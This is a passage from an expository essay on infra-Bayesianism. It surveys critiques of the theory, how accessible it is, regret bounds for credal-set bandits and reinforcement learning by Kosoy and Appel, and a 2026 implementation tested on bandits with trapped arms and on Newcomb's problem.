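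The reader expected a good agent to succeed even without that condition. Kosoy thought this was probably impossible, because an agent that sees something its hypothesis rules out has to drop the hypothesis and can't keep following the plan based on it. She later corrected part of her reply after her spouse noticed that she had misdescribed infra-Bayesian physicalism. A physicalist agent would take only one box in a repeated version of the transparent game, although it would still depart from updateless decision theory in more complicated games. The reader remained unconvinced and decided not to study the theory in depth.

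In April 2023 Matolcsi wrote that, as far as he knew, physicalism had not produced any actual results. Kosoy called this unfair because the original article contained theorems, though not major ones. Matolcsi agreed that he might have been unfair and proposed distinguishing internal results from external ones. Cauchy's integral formula is an internal result of complex analysis because it is about the theory's own objects. The proof of the prime number theorem is an external result because people cared about prime numbers before complex analysis existed. He counted the work on Newcomb's problem as external and most of the rest as internal. He also thought people overestimated the theory. For example, a group of young researchers had asked him whether they could already combine competing scientific theories in one infra-Bayesian model.

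Kosoy partly agreed, but argued that the boundary depends on the problem. If the goal is a mathematical theory of agents, a regret bound for bandits is a step towards it. A strong enough bound would be evidence that an algorithm was close to general intelligence. This argument is reasonable, but it gives an outsider no way to tell an early step from a dead end. Kosoy was comfortable with a programme that had only internal results for a long time, and acknowledged that not everyone would be.

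Matolcsi had ended his review by hoping for a follow-up in one or two years on whether anyone had found better performance guarantees, or a version of physicalism without the monotonicity principle. He thought the principle was too deeply built in to remove without changing the whole framework, and argued in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle, and I think this is a problem* (2023) that it was a problem for the wider theory too. Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent allows for anything to be simulated somewhere.

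By April 2025 he had partial answers to both questions. Ogren had removed the monotonicity principle by changing the bridge transform, and *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025) announced regret bounds for a very general class of problems. The review may not have prompted either, since Kosoy and Appel had worried about monotonicity since 2021. Nobody has shown that a hypothesis class of realistic size is enough to keep an agent away from the stove.

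### A text with few readers

According to Matolcsi, Kosoy believed that only three people, including the two authors, fully understood the 2020 posts. A commenter asked who the third was.

LessWrong's page *Infra-Bayesianism* lists each post's estimated reading time and number of comments. The first three posts are estimated to take 82 minutes and five posts of proofs another 153, though these estimates are based on a reading speed better suited to ordinary prose than to functional analysis. The introduction has 62 comments, the post on the basic mathematics has 20, the post on decision theory has 7, and the five proof posts have none. A later post, *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, has an estimated reading time of an hour and one comment. People may have checked the proofs without commenting or discussed them on Discord, but an outsider can't tell from the page.

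The theory's vocabulary also changed over time. "Belief functions" became "laws" and losses replaced utilities, so newcomers had to translate between old and recent posts. Matolcsi found physicalism harder still. Its standard building blocks include probability distributions over convex sets of distributions over sets of sets of computations, and he struggled to calculate even the simplest example.

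Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy have since added a note to their introduction advising people not to start there because the notation is obsolete. They also say that the sequence contains some results that appear nowhere else, so a specialist may still need it. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy recommends making informative writing easy to skim, with the overall picture and conclusions before the technical details. This is especially important for a theory that takes months to learn, because readers have to decide whether it is worth the time.

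### Attempts to explain it

Other people started to rewrite the theory within five months. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, posted in January 2021, Adam Shimi praised the intuitions in the original posts and blamed the difficulty mainly on the complexity of the theory. Two shorter introductions appeared in May 2022, followed in September by a set of exercises and a video series for beginners. The videos received 140 points, compared with 111 for the original introduction. In 2023 a user called Lorxus posted a heavily mathematical "redistillation" of about 12,000 words. Funders had paid for other explanations.

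In March 2023 John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. Matolcsi responded with his non-technical explanation, which presents the agent's life as a game against Murphy. The agent discovers the law that binds Murphy by noticing that some things don't go as badly as they could.

The game also shows why the theory uses convex sets. Suppose a law allows Murphy to choose from a set of probability distributions. If Murphy could also choose any mixture of them, the agent would be no worse off, because a mixture is never worse for the agent than the worst distribution in it. Theorists can therefore include all the mixtures from the start, which makes the set convex.

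A reading group asked Matolcsi whether someone could offer an infra-Bayesian agent a series of bets that together guarantee it a loss. He was fairly sure this was impossible. An agent with enough computing power plans ahead, and if it doesn't know whether a probability is above or below one half, it can refuse both sides of an even bet.

Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) is a more systematic course of five main posts, most of which have their longer proofs on separate pages. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) explains the motivation for the theory. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) then covers the parts of ordinary reinforcement learning that have infra-Bayesian counterparts, using the notation of the later posts. The third post introduces credal sets.

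In Gelb's version, the hypothesis that the coin's probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45 is simply that interval. The 2020 version represents it as a set of a-measures, in which each distribution in the interval is paired with the number 0. The set must also contain every pair that is at least as good for the agent whatever its utility function, such as the same distributions paired with 0.2, even though these extra pairs never affect the worst case. Readers have to learn all this before the 2020 version introduces an agent.

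With credal sets, the definition of regret changes in only one respect. The worst expected loss in a credal set takes the place of the expected loss in a single environment:

Infra-Bayesian regret = (worst expected loss in credal set C) − (lowest worst-case loss that any policy achieves in C)

Gelb can leave out a-measures at this stage because an agent that fixes its whole policy at the start never has to update its beliefs. Gelb postponed Newcomb's problem, which needs a more general kind of hypothesis, to a December 2025 post.

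The simpler text was also easier to check. A reader of the post on reinforcement learning noticed that the formula for total loss used only the current observation, although an earlier definition let the loss depend on the whole history. The correction was accepted in a reply.

### Pathak's questions

Vinayak Pathak, a learning theorist who has published on the field's standard methods, read Gelb's posts and questioned one of the main arguments for infra-Bayesianism, that an agent cannot have a hypothesis that takes more computing than the agent can do. Pathak accepted that a learner can't exactly simulate a process that needs that much computing, but asked when learning requires an exact simulation.

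Pathak gave an example with graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. An unknown function assigns a whole number to every graph, and the learner has two hypotheses about it. The number is the size of either the largest group in which every point is joined to every other or the largest group in which no two points are joined. Nobody knows a fast general method for computing either number. But the learner can ask about a graph of ten points that are all joined to one another. The answer is 10 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so one question identifies the correct hypothesis. Pathak concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole hypothesis class, not on how hard each hypothesis is to compute.

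Demski and Garrabrant had argued that a learner must work out what each hypothesis predicts before it can update. Pathak's learner avoids this difficulty by choosing a question that is easy to answer under both hypotheses. An agent in the real world can't always choose its questions, and it also has to use what it learns. If its reward depends on the number for a large, irregular graph, it can't compute that number even though it knows which function is correct. The example therefore weakens the claim that complex hypotheses are impossible to learn, but an agent may still be unable to plan with them.

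Pathak had also expected credal sets to play a different part in the definition of regret. Theorists usually require a learner's ordinary regret to be low either in every environment or on average under a prior. Pathak suggested using a credal set of priors and requiring

max over priors ζ in C of [ average regret when the environment is drawn from ζ ]

to be low. If C contains every possible prior, this is the worst-case requirement, and if it contains only one, it is the Bayesian requirement. This is an elegant way to connect the two, and it would suit an agent whose hypothesis class contains the truth but whose designers can't agree on a prior.

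Pathak's measure does not suit the problem that infra-Bayesianism was meant to solve. In the betting game where each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, an agent that knew the whole sequence would win two points per pair. A learner that can't predict the odd bits can guarantee only one, so by Pathak's measure it loses a point on every pair forever. Its infra-Bayesian regret is zero, because nobody who knew only the repetition could guarantee more. In the same discussion, Pathak admitted to getting sidetracked by credal sets and forgetting "the original goal".

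### Exposure and access

These exchanges support the view that publishing the theory exposed it to correction. Kosoy publicly withdrew one proposal and corrected one claim, and the discussions that led her to do so are still available to read. The forum also seems to have welcomed careful criticism. Matolcsi's review received 109 points, nearly as many as the introduction it criticised, whereas a short post called *Against Infrabayesianism* scored −15.

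But the corrections concerned new proposals, examples and explanations, not the 2020 proofs. The critic who went furthest into the mathematics had Kosoy answering his questions for three months. Other readers mostly responded to that critic's posts or to Gelb's, which are much easier to follow. For its first few years, the full theory was therefore accessible mainly to people who could get help from its authors.

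Because the theory was published, outsiders could try to make it more accessible, and Shimi, Matolcsi and Gelb each wrote a version. This was slow, since Gelb's first post came out almost five years after the theory did, and the rewrites have mainly reached people who already read alignment forums. The nLab, a wiki for research mathematicians, has an entry called *Infra-Bayesianism*, but it is only a few sentences long and nobody has revised it since May 2023.

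## Bandit and reinforcement-learning results, 2024 to 2026

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel had regret bounds only for toy settings, so nobody knew how well an infra-Bayesian agent would learn in general. Since 2024 they have proved much broader bounds and published them in ordinary learning-theory papers. Readers who know that field can follow the papers' set-up without knowing what an a-measure or the Nirvana trick is.

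### Bandits with a credal set for each arm

Kosoy's 2024 thesis is about bandits, where nothing carries over from one pull to the next except what the agent has learned. In an ordinary stochastic bandit, each arm has one fixed probability distribution of rewards. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a credal set of distributions over outcomes, and an outcome can contain more information than the reward. After the agent pulls an arm x, an imaginary opponent called "nature" chooses a distribution from that arm's credal set. The agent then sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y). Nature can choose differently every time, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.

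A hypothesis H assigns a credal set H(x) to every arm x. The agent knows which hypotheses are possible but not which one is true. If it did know, it could guarantee itself this expected reward on each round:

V(H) = max over arms x of [ min over distributions in H(x) of the expected value of r(x, y) ]

Regret measures how far the agent's own guarantee falls short of this over N rounds:

Regret(H, N) = N × V(H) − (lowest expected total reward that nature can give the agent without violating H)

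In adversarial bandits, an older model of an unpredictable opponent, theorists usually compare the agent with the best single arm in hindsight. Kosoy can't do this because nature chooses an outcome only for the arm the agent has pulled, so the rewards the other arms would have given are undefined. The maximin benchmark is weaker, but it allows infinitely many arms, and very similar arms can have very different rewards. The usual bounds for adversarial bandits require either a limited number of arms or a regular relationship between arm and reward.

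### Two sets of traffic lights

Kosoy gives the example of a city whose residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema. A third road crosses both routes, so there are two sets of traffic lights. Every day the algorithm sets the lights and then counts the trips on each road. The average number of trips by residents is constant but unknown, and so is the average amount of cross traffic. The hypotheses don't specify how residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema, because that depends on the weather, the films and the lights.

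At each crossing, let R be the number of seconds for which the residents' light is red and G the number for which it is green. Cross traffic has a red light while the residents have a green one. A driver meets a red light with a probability equal to the fraction of time it is red, and then waits for half its length on average. The total waiting time at the crossing is therefore

½ × (R² × residents' trips + G² × cross traffic) / (R + G)

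Suppose that R and G can each be 20 or 40 seconds. Under hypothesis 1, residents make 0.8 trips a day on average and cross traffic is 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the most a road can carry. The table gives the total waiting time at both crossings for four settings:

| Lights that differ from 20 seconds | All residents go to the beach | All residents go to the cinema | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
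| None | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Residents' red at the cinema crossing is 40 | 5.7 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Residents' red at the beach crossing is 40 | 12.3 | 5.7 | 12.3 |
| Residents' red at both crossings is 40 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Someone sure that everybody would go to the beach would slow down the cinema traffic and save a little time. The maximin choice is to set every light to 20 seconds, which keeps the waiting time at 6.0 wherever the residents go.

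Under hypothesis 2, residents make only 0.2 trips and cross traffic is 0.6. Setting every light to 20 seconds would give a waiting time of 7.0. Giving the residents a 40-second red light at both crossings would reduce it to 6.7, the best guarantee under this hypothesis. The algorithm has to find out which of the two hypotheses is true, but it never has to predict where the residents will go.

### How the IUCB algorithm learns

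Kosoy's algorithm is called IUCB, for imprecise upper confidence bound. It adapts a standard method for bandits, in which the agent acts on the most optimistic hypothesis that still fits the data:

1. The agent starts with every hypothesis in its class as a candidate.
2. It finds the candidate with the highest guaranteed reward V and pulls the arm that is best under that candidate.
3. It keeps pulling this arm and calculates the average outcome. After τ pulls, it checks how far the average is from the nearest average that the candidate allows. It continues as long as this distance is below a threshold proportional to 1/√τ, since chance alone can produce a gap of about that size.
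4. When the distance passes the threshold, the agent discards the candidates that do not fit the data and returns to step 2.

In the traffic example, the promised waiting time is 6.0 under hypothesis 1 and 6.7 under hypothesis 2, so the agent first sets every light to 20 seconds. If hypothesis 2 is true, residents' trips average about 0.2 a day instead of 0.8. The agent soon discards hypothesis 1 and lengthens the residents' red lights. Until then, its regret is about 0.3 per day.

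A false candidate does no harm as long as outcomes match its predictions. The agent picked the most optimistic candidate, so it then receives roughly the reward that candidate predicted, which is at least as high as the reward predicted by the true hypothesis. If the average outcome is a distance d from what the candidate allows, the agent loses at most about d per pull. Over a run of τ pulls with d below c/√τ, it therefore loses at most about τ × c/√τ = c√τ. If changes of candidate divide N rounds into m runs, the total loss is at most c√(mN). For example, over four runs of 2,500 pulls each, the agent loses up to 4 × 50c = 200c, which equals c√(4 × 10,000).

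To keep m small, the hypotheses must be structured so that each failure rules out many of them at once. Kosoy's bound applies to linear classes, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome, such as "trips to the beach and trips to the cinema add up to 0.8 on average". It doesn't cover hypotheses that set only a minimum, such as "at least 0.8". Kosoy found that simple examples with inequalities about the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. The bound also requires the reward to be a convex function of the outcome and not to change too quickly as the outcome changes.

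Hypotheses can still leave out something important. In Kosoy's medical example, a doctor chooses drug doses every month for a patient with three symptoms. The doctor knows how the drugs affect symptom A, apart from one number that depends on the patient, and how symptom C depends on the drugs and the other two symptoms. Symptom B depends on the patient's history in a way nobody understands. The algorithm can learn the unknown numbers and look for the doses that work best if B behaves in the worst possible way.

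Requiring linear equations seems to exclude an agent that sees only its reward, except in an ordinary stochastic bandit. A single linear equation for the average reward either determines it or does not constrain it at all. Kosoy avoids this by recording the reward, its square, its cube and so on as separate parts of the outcome. A hypothesis can then relate the average reward to the average squared reward without determining either.

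### The bound and the missing factor of D

For linear classes, Kosoy proved that IUCB's regret over N rounds is at most about

C × D² × √N

if one ignores logarithmic factors. Here D is the dimension of the hypothesis class, roughly the number of unknown quantities that the agent has to learn. C depends on the geometry of the class and the outcomes but not on N. Average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the agent eventually does about as well as if it had known the true hypothesis.

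Geometry matters because outcomes can almost satisfy a hypothesis's equations without being close to anything the hypothesis allows. For example, the possible distributions over three outcomes form a triangle, and a hypothesis can be a line that crosses it. If the line cuts across a corner at a shallow angle to one side, a point further along that side may be very close to the line's extension outside the triangle but far from the part inside. Such a point nearly satisfies the equations, but the reward guaranteed by the hypothesis may be quite wrong.

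Ordinary stochastic linear bandits are a special case of this setting. Dani and colleagues showed in 2008 that an algorithm can achieve a regret of about D√N there and that no algorithm can do much better, so the same lower limit applies to Kosoy's more general setting. Kosoy's bound is worse than theirs by a factor of D in this special case, as noted in the thesis. If D is 10, the agent may need 100 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. The thesis also proves lower bounds for some other special cases.

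Kosoy's bound grows more slowly with the number of rounds, N, than an earlier bound for learning to play zero-sum games. Tian and colleagues proved in 2021 a bound that grows with N^(2/3), while Kosoy's grows with √N. Over a million rounds, these factors reach 10,000 and 1,000, each multiplied by a constant. The earlier result covers games with states that change during play, whereas Kosoy's bandits have no states, but it requires a finite number of actions. Kosoy concluded that neither result is simply better.

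Kosoy published a revised version of the thesis in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in July 2025, eight months after submitting it. The 75-page article has a new subtitle, *Representing Irreducible Uncertainty as a Zero-Sum Game*. It adds a limit on regret that holds with high probability as well as on average, and has no section on lower bounds. The journal's editors and peer reviewers examined a central result of the programme, whereas the Alignment Forum assigns nobody to do this.

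### Models that leave part of the answer open

Appel and Kosoy next looked for bounds that did not require linear equations. They started from decision-making with structured observations, a general theory of interactive learning by Dylan Foster and colleagues. In each round the agent takes an action, receives an observation and uses both to calculate its reward. In the original theory, a model assigns a single probability distribution over observations to each action. Appel and Kosoy let it assign a convex set of distributions, from which nature chooses.

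Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities work fairly well for describing its own movements and the objects it handles, but the people in the house are much less predictable and may respond to what the robot did last week. A set-valued model can describe the objects precisely and leave the people's behaviour open within limits. Most earlier work on robust reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty by training the agent in a simulation and assuming that reality stays within a certain distance of it. Appel and Kosoy wanted an agent that could learn directly from the real environment.

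Several set-valued models can be true at once if they differ only in how detailed they are. An agent with low regret for every model in its class will, on average, earn at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees. This partly answers the complaint that maximin is too pessimistic. If the world follows a helpful rule and the class includes a model with that rule, the agent's guarantee improves, even if the agent initially allowed for much worse. The guarantee does not cover good outcomes that none of the agent's models explains.

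The theory also covers episodic reinforcement learning. A single "action" can be the agent's whole policy for one episode, and the "observation" can be everything that happens during it. Tian and colleagues had found environments of this kind where regret relative to the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Appel and Kosoy avoid this result because they measure regret against the maximin reward instead, as they do for bandits.

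### What the decision-estimation coefficient measures

A learner should either do well or find out why it is doing badly. Foster and colleagues turned this idea into a number, the decision-estimation coefficient. The agent has an estimate M̄ of what each action leads to, and chooses probabilities p for its actions. Some models in the class would produce data so similar to M̄ that the agent could hardly tell the difference. The coefficient is the highest regret that any of these look-alikes can cause if the agent chooses p as well as possible:

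dec(ε) = min over p of [ max over look-alikes M of (best expected reward under M − expected reward of p under M) ]

A model counts as a look-alike if its average squared Hellinger distance from M̄, over actions drawn from p, is at most ε². The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

In a two-armed machine, one arm wins with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.4, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Its estimate M̄ is that both arms win with probability 0.55. If it tosses a coin to choose an arm, both hypotheses are at an average squared distance of about 0.012 from M̄. If ε² is larger than this, the agent can't tell the hypotheses apart, and tossing a coin is its best option. It then wins 0.55 points per pull on average instead of 0.7, so the coefficient is 0.15. If ε² is smaller, neither hypothesis is a look-alike,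 and the coefficient is zero because the results of the pulls will show that the estimate is wrong.

Set-valued models required three changes. Appel and Kosoy first replaced the ordinary distance with one that depends on direction. Suppose the estimate puts a coin's probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.5, while a model allows anything from 0.3 to 0.6. The distance from the estimate to the model is zero because the model allows every probability in the estimate. The distance from the model to the estimate is not zero, because the estimate excludes some probabilities the model allows, such as 0.3.

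They also calculate the agent's expected reward from the estimate instead of the model, since the actual outcome may be better than the model's worst case. Finally, they replace the sharp cutoff for similar models with a gradual one, so a model whose squared distance is twice the limit still counts, but with half the weight. They call the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient.

### From estimates to a regret bound

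The algorithm, called Estimations to Decisions, or E2D, repeats three steps:

1. An estimator uses the history so far to produce an estimate of what each action leads to.
2. The agent chooses the action probabilities that minimise the coefficient for this estimate.
3. It draws an action at random from these probabilities and passes the resulting observation to the estimator.

The estimator can be inaccurate, meaning its estimates conflict with the true model, or too optimistic, meaning it predicts more reward than the agent receives. In the original theory, an accurate estimator can't be very optimistic, but with set-valued models it can. Suppose the true model allows any winning probability from 0.3 to 0.7. An estimator that always predicts 0.7 agrees perfectly with the model, but if nature always chooses 0.3, it overestimates the expected reward by 0.4 every round.

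Let β be a limit on the estimator's total squared distance from the true model over T rounds, and α a limit on its total overestimate of the reward. The agent's regret is then at most about

T × dec(ε) + α, where ε² = β/T

The first term covers the gap between what the true model guarantees and what the estimator predicts. The second covers the gap between that prediction and the reward the agent receives. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, the first term is proportional to √(βT). When α and β grow slowly, total regret then grows at roughly the same √T rate as in Kosoy's bandits.

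Averaging past outcomes may let the total overestimate grow in proportion to T, which is not good enough. Appel and Kosoy's estimator instead imitates a prediction market, as Kosoy's forecaster did in 2017. They proved bounds on its errors that depend on the number of models in the class or, for an infinite class, on how many models are needed to approximate all the others.

Appel and Kosoy also proved a lower bound on regret in terms of the coefficient. The coefficient determines which classes an agent can learn with regret proportional to some power of T smaller than one, so that average regret falls towards zero at a reasonable speed. It does not give the exact rate of learning, because the upper and lower bounds don't match.

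### The results for linear bandits and episodes

For linear bandits, the new theory improves the dependence on the dimension from D² to D, removing the factor that separated Kosoy's 2024 bound from the known one. The improvement is only in how much data the agent needs. Appel and Kosoy do not address how much computation E2D would take, and step 2 requires the agent to search all its models and actions in every round.

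For episodic reinforcement learning, let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and T the number of episodes. Without logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

- **Tian and colleagues:** H² × (S × A × T²)^(1/3)
- **Appel and Kosoy:** H × √(S³ × A × T)

The newer bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. If one also ignores constants, it is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. With 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, that threshold is about 3,200 episodes for 10 states and about 32 billion for 100 states. The new result is therefore an improvement for small problems or extremely long learning periods.

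Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret. An existing algorithm comes close for zero-sum games, but it has to observe the opponent's actions. That requirement makes little sense if the opponent stands for everything the agent doesn't understand.

Matolcsi complained in 2023 that most infra-Bayesian theorems were about the theory's own objects. These bounds, by contrast, concern learning in zero-sum games, which other researchers had already studied for their own reasons. Those researchers had published a bound that Appel and Kosoy could try to beat.

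Kosoy's other 2025 paper introduces ambiguous online learning, in which the learner can predict several possible labels at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the true label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Without the second condition, the learner could always be right by naming every label. Suppose the true hypothesis is that a viewer will next watch either a comedy or a western, and the viewer picks the comedy. Predicting "comedy or western" is correct, but "comedy, western or horror" is a mistake.

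Kosoy showed that, for every hypothesis class, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes over N rounds is constant, about √N, or about N, up to logarithmic factors. No class has an intermediate rate such as N^(2/3).

### The first working program

All of these results are theorems about algorithms, and proving them did not require running the algorithms. In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues, the SPAR group that Paul Rapoport mentored, described what they call the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted their paper.

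The program stores beliefs as a-measures. An infradistribution normally contains infinitely many of these, but most never affect the worst case. The program keeps only the corners of the set, just as a polygon can be described by its corners. The update rule maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never adds corners to the list. At each step the program calculates the worst-case value of each candidate policy, follows the best one and updates its beliefs.

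Aryal and colleagues first checked that the program reduces to a Bayesian agent when it has only one a-measure. In four ordinary two-armed bandits with matched random numbers, the two agents made exactly the same choices.

The next test used a machine with two arms. The first arm wins with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change arbitrarily before each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 points per pull. Its regret is highest, at 0.3 per pull, when the first arm wins with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.4. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better can have a regret of up to 0.5 per pull.

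The comparison is weak because the Bayesian agents in the experiment were certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm, but they argue that this choice depends on a prior that the known limits do not determine.

Another test used Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking only the opaque box earns 10q on average, and taking both earns 11 − 10q. Taking only the opaque box is better when q is above 0.55, and the program switched to it at this point. But its designers had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that the program can represent such a problem and choose correctly, but it doesn't test Kosoy's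 claim that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn how the game works by playing it.

### Safe worlds and trapped arms

In the last experiment, the agent did have to learn which of two arms wins with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. A safe world has no trap, but in a risky world the arm that wins more often is trapped and occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points. The reported figures are for runs of 100 pulls, with a 1% chance of this loss on each pull of the trapped arm.

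The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was safe or risky, and ordinary probabilities for which arm was which. Aryal and colleagues compared it with two kinds of Bayesian agent. A greedy one always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward, and one that uses Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. Regret here is relative to an agent that knows the true world:

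| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Agent's prior probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
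| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

With an accurate prior, the greedy Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in mostly risky worlds and far better in mostly safe ones. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had lower median regret and fewer catastrophes than Thompson sampling with an accurate prior. But it outperformed Bayesian agents by a wide margin only when their priors were badly wrong.

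A Bayesian could have avoided this disaster without an accurate prior. If the probability of a risky world is q, the higher-reward arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10q per pull, and the other arm has 0.3. A greedy Bayesian therefore prefers the lower-reward arm whenever q is above 4%. One with a prior of 5% would have behaved much like the infra-Bayesian agent, but the experiment's misspecified prior was 1%.

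In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6 points over 100 pulls, close to the maximum of 40, which comes from always choosing the lower-paying arm. It learned which arm paid more but then avoided it because that arm might be trapped. No amount of safe experience changes this caution, since the agent never assigns a probability to the world being safe.

Aryal and colleagues list as a limitation that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of pulls. This is partly because they measure regret against an agent that knows the true environment, whereas Kosoy measures it against the best guarantee under the true hypothesis. On the machine with changing probabilities, always pulling the second arm has no regret by Kosoy's definition. The program therefore can't confirm or refute her bounds. It also handles only stateless problems with finitely many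 outcomes and small sets of hypotheses.

### Readers outside alignment

Aryal and colleagues cite recent work on credal sets by computer scientists with no apparent connection to the programme. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) develops a way to compute with imprecise probabilities through increasingly accurate finite approximations, and allows for vaguely defined events. In one example, a sensor's readings are sometimes ambiguous and the limits of a critical range are uncertain. The method puts the probability that the measured value is in that range between 0.1 and 0.7, while a conventional calculation with sharp limits gives 0.4.

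The interest is so far one-sided, since the paper by Edalat and colleagues cites no work on infra-Bayesianism. That work might have been useful to them. They update a credal set by conditioning each distribution separately, which is the naive update that makes an agent abandon its own plan in the games COPY and REVERSE HEADS. This causes no trouble when one only wants the range of possible probabilities, but they name sequential decisions as a topic for future work, and dynamic consistency matters there.

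Infra-Bayesianism is more likely to reach researchers who work on bandits or zero-sum games now than it was in 2020, because they can find Kosoy's article in a standard journal and compare its bound with others. Those who read it may never learn that the work began as part of a plan for aligning AI, which the article's introduction does not mention.

### How far this is from a general agent

These papers mainly address nonrealizability, one of the five problems that Kosoy found in AIXI. They show that an agent can learn a partial description of its environment and exploit it, with proven bounds on its regret, however the rest of the environment behaves. This was the central goal set out in 2020, and Kosoy and Appel have now largely achieved it for bandits and episodic reinforcement learning.

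These results make less progress on computation. Infra-Bayesianism originally gave up exact descriptions of the world because they were too complex. A partial model may be much simpler, but the agent still has to find it, and an algorithm that has to search an entire class of models at every step brings the complexity problem back in another form.

The bounds also depend on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. In each round of a bandit and each new episode, the true model guarantees the same reward regardless of the agent's earlier actions. Even in the 2026 experiment, an agent that falls into the "trap" loses 1,000 points and then continues. A general agent, however, cannot start over, and some of its actions are irreversible.

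Every agent in these papers can calculate its reward from its own actions and observations. Kosoy wants an AI to care about things it never observes and to learn from people what those things are. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is supposed to make this possible, but it had no regret bounds in 2025. Somebody would still have to give Appel and Kosoy's household robot a class of models small enough to search and a formula for what the people in the house want.
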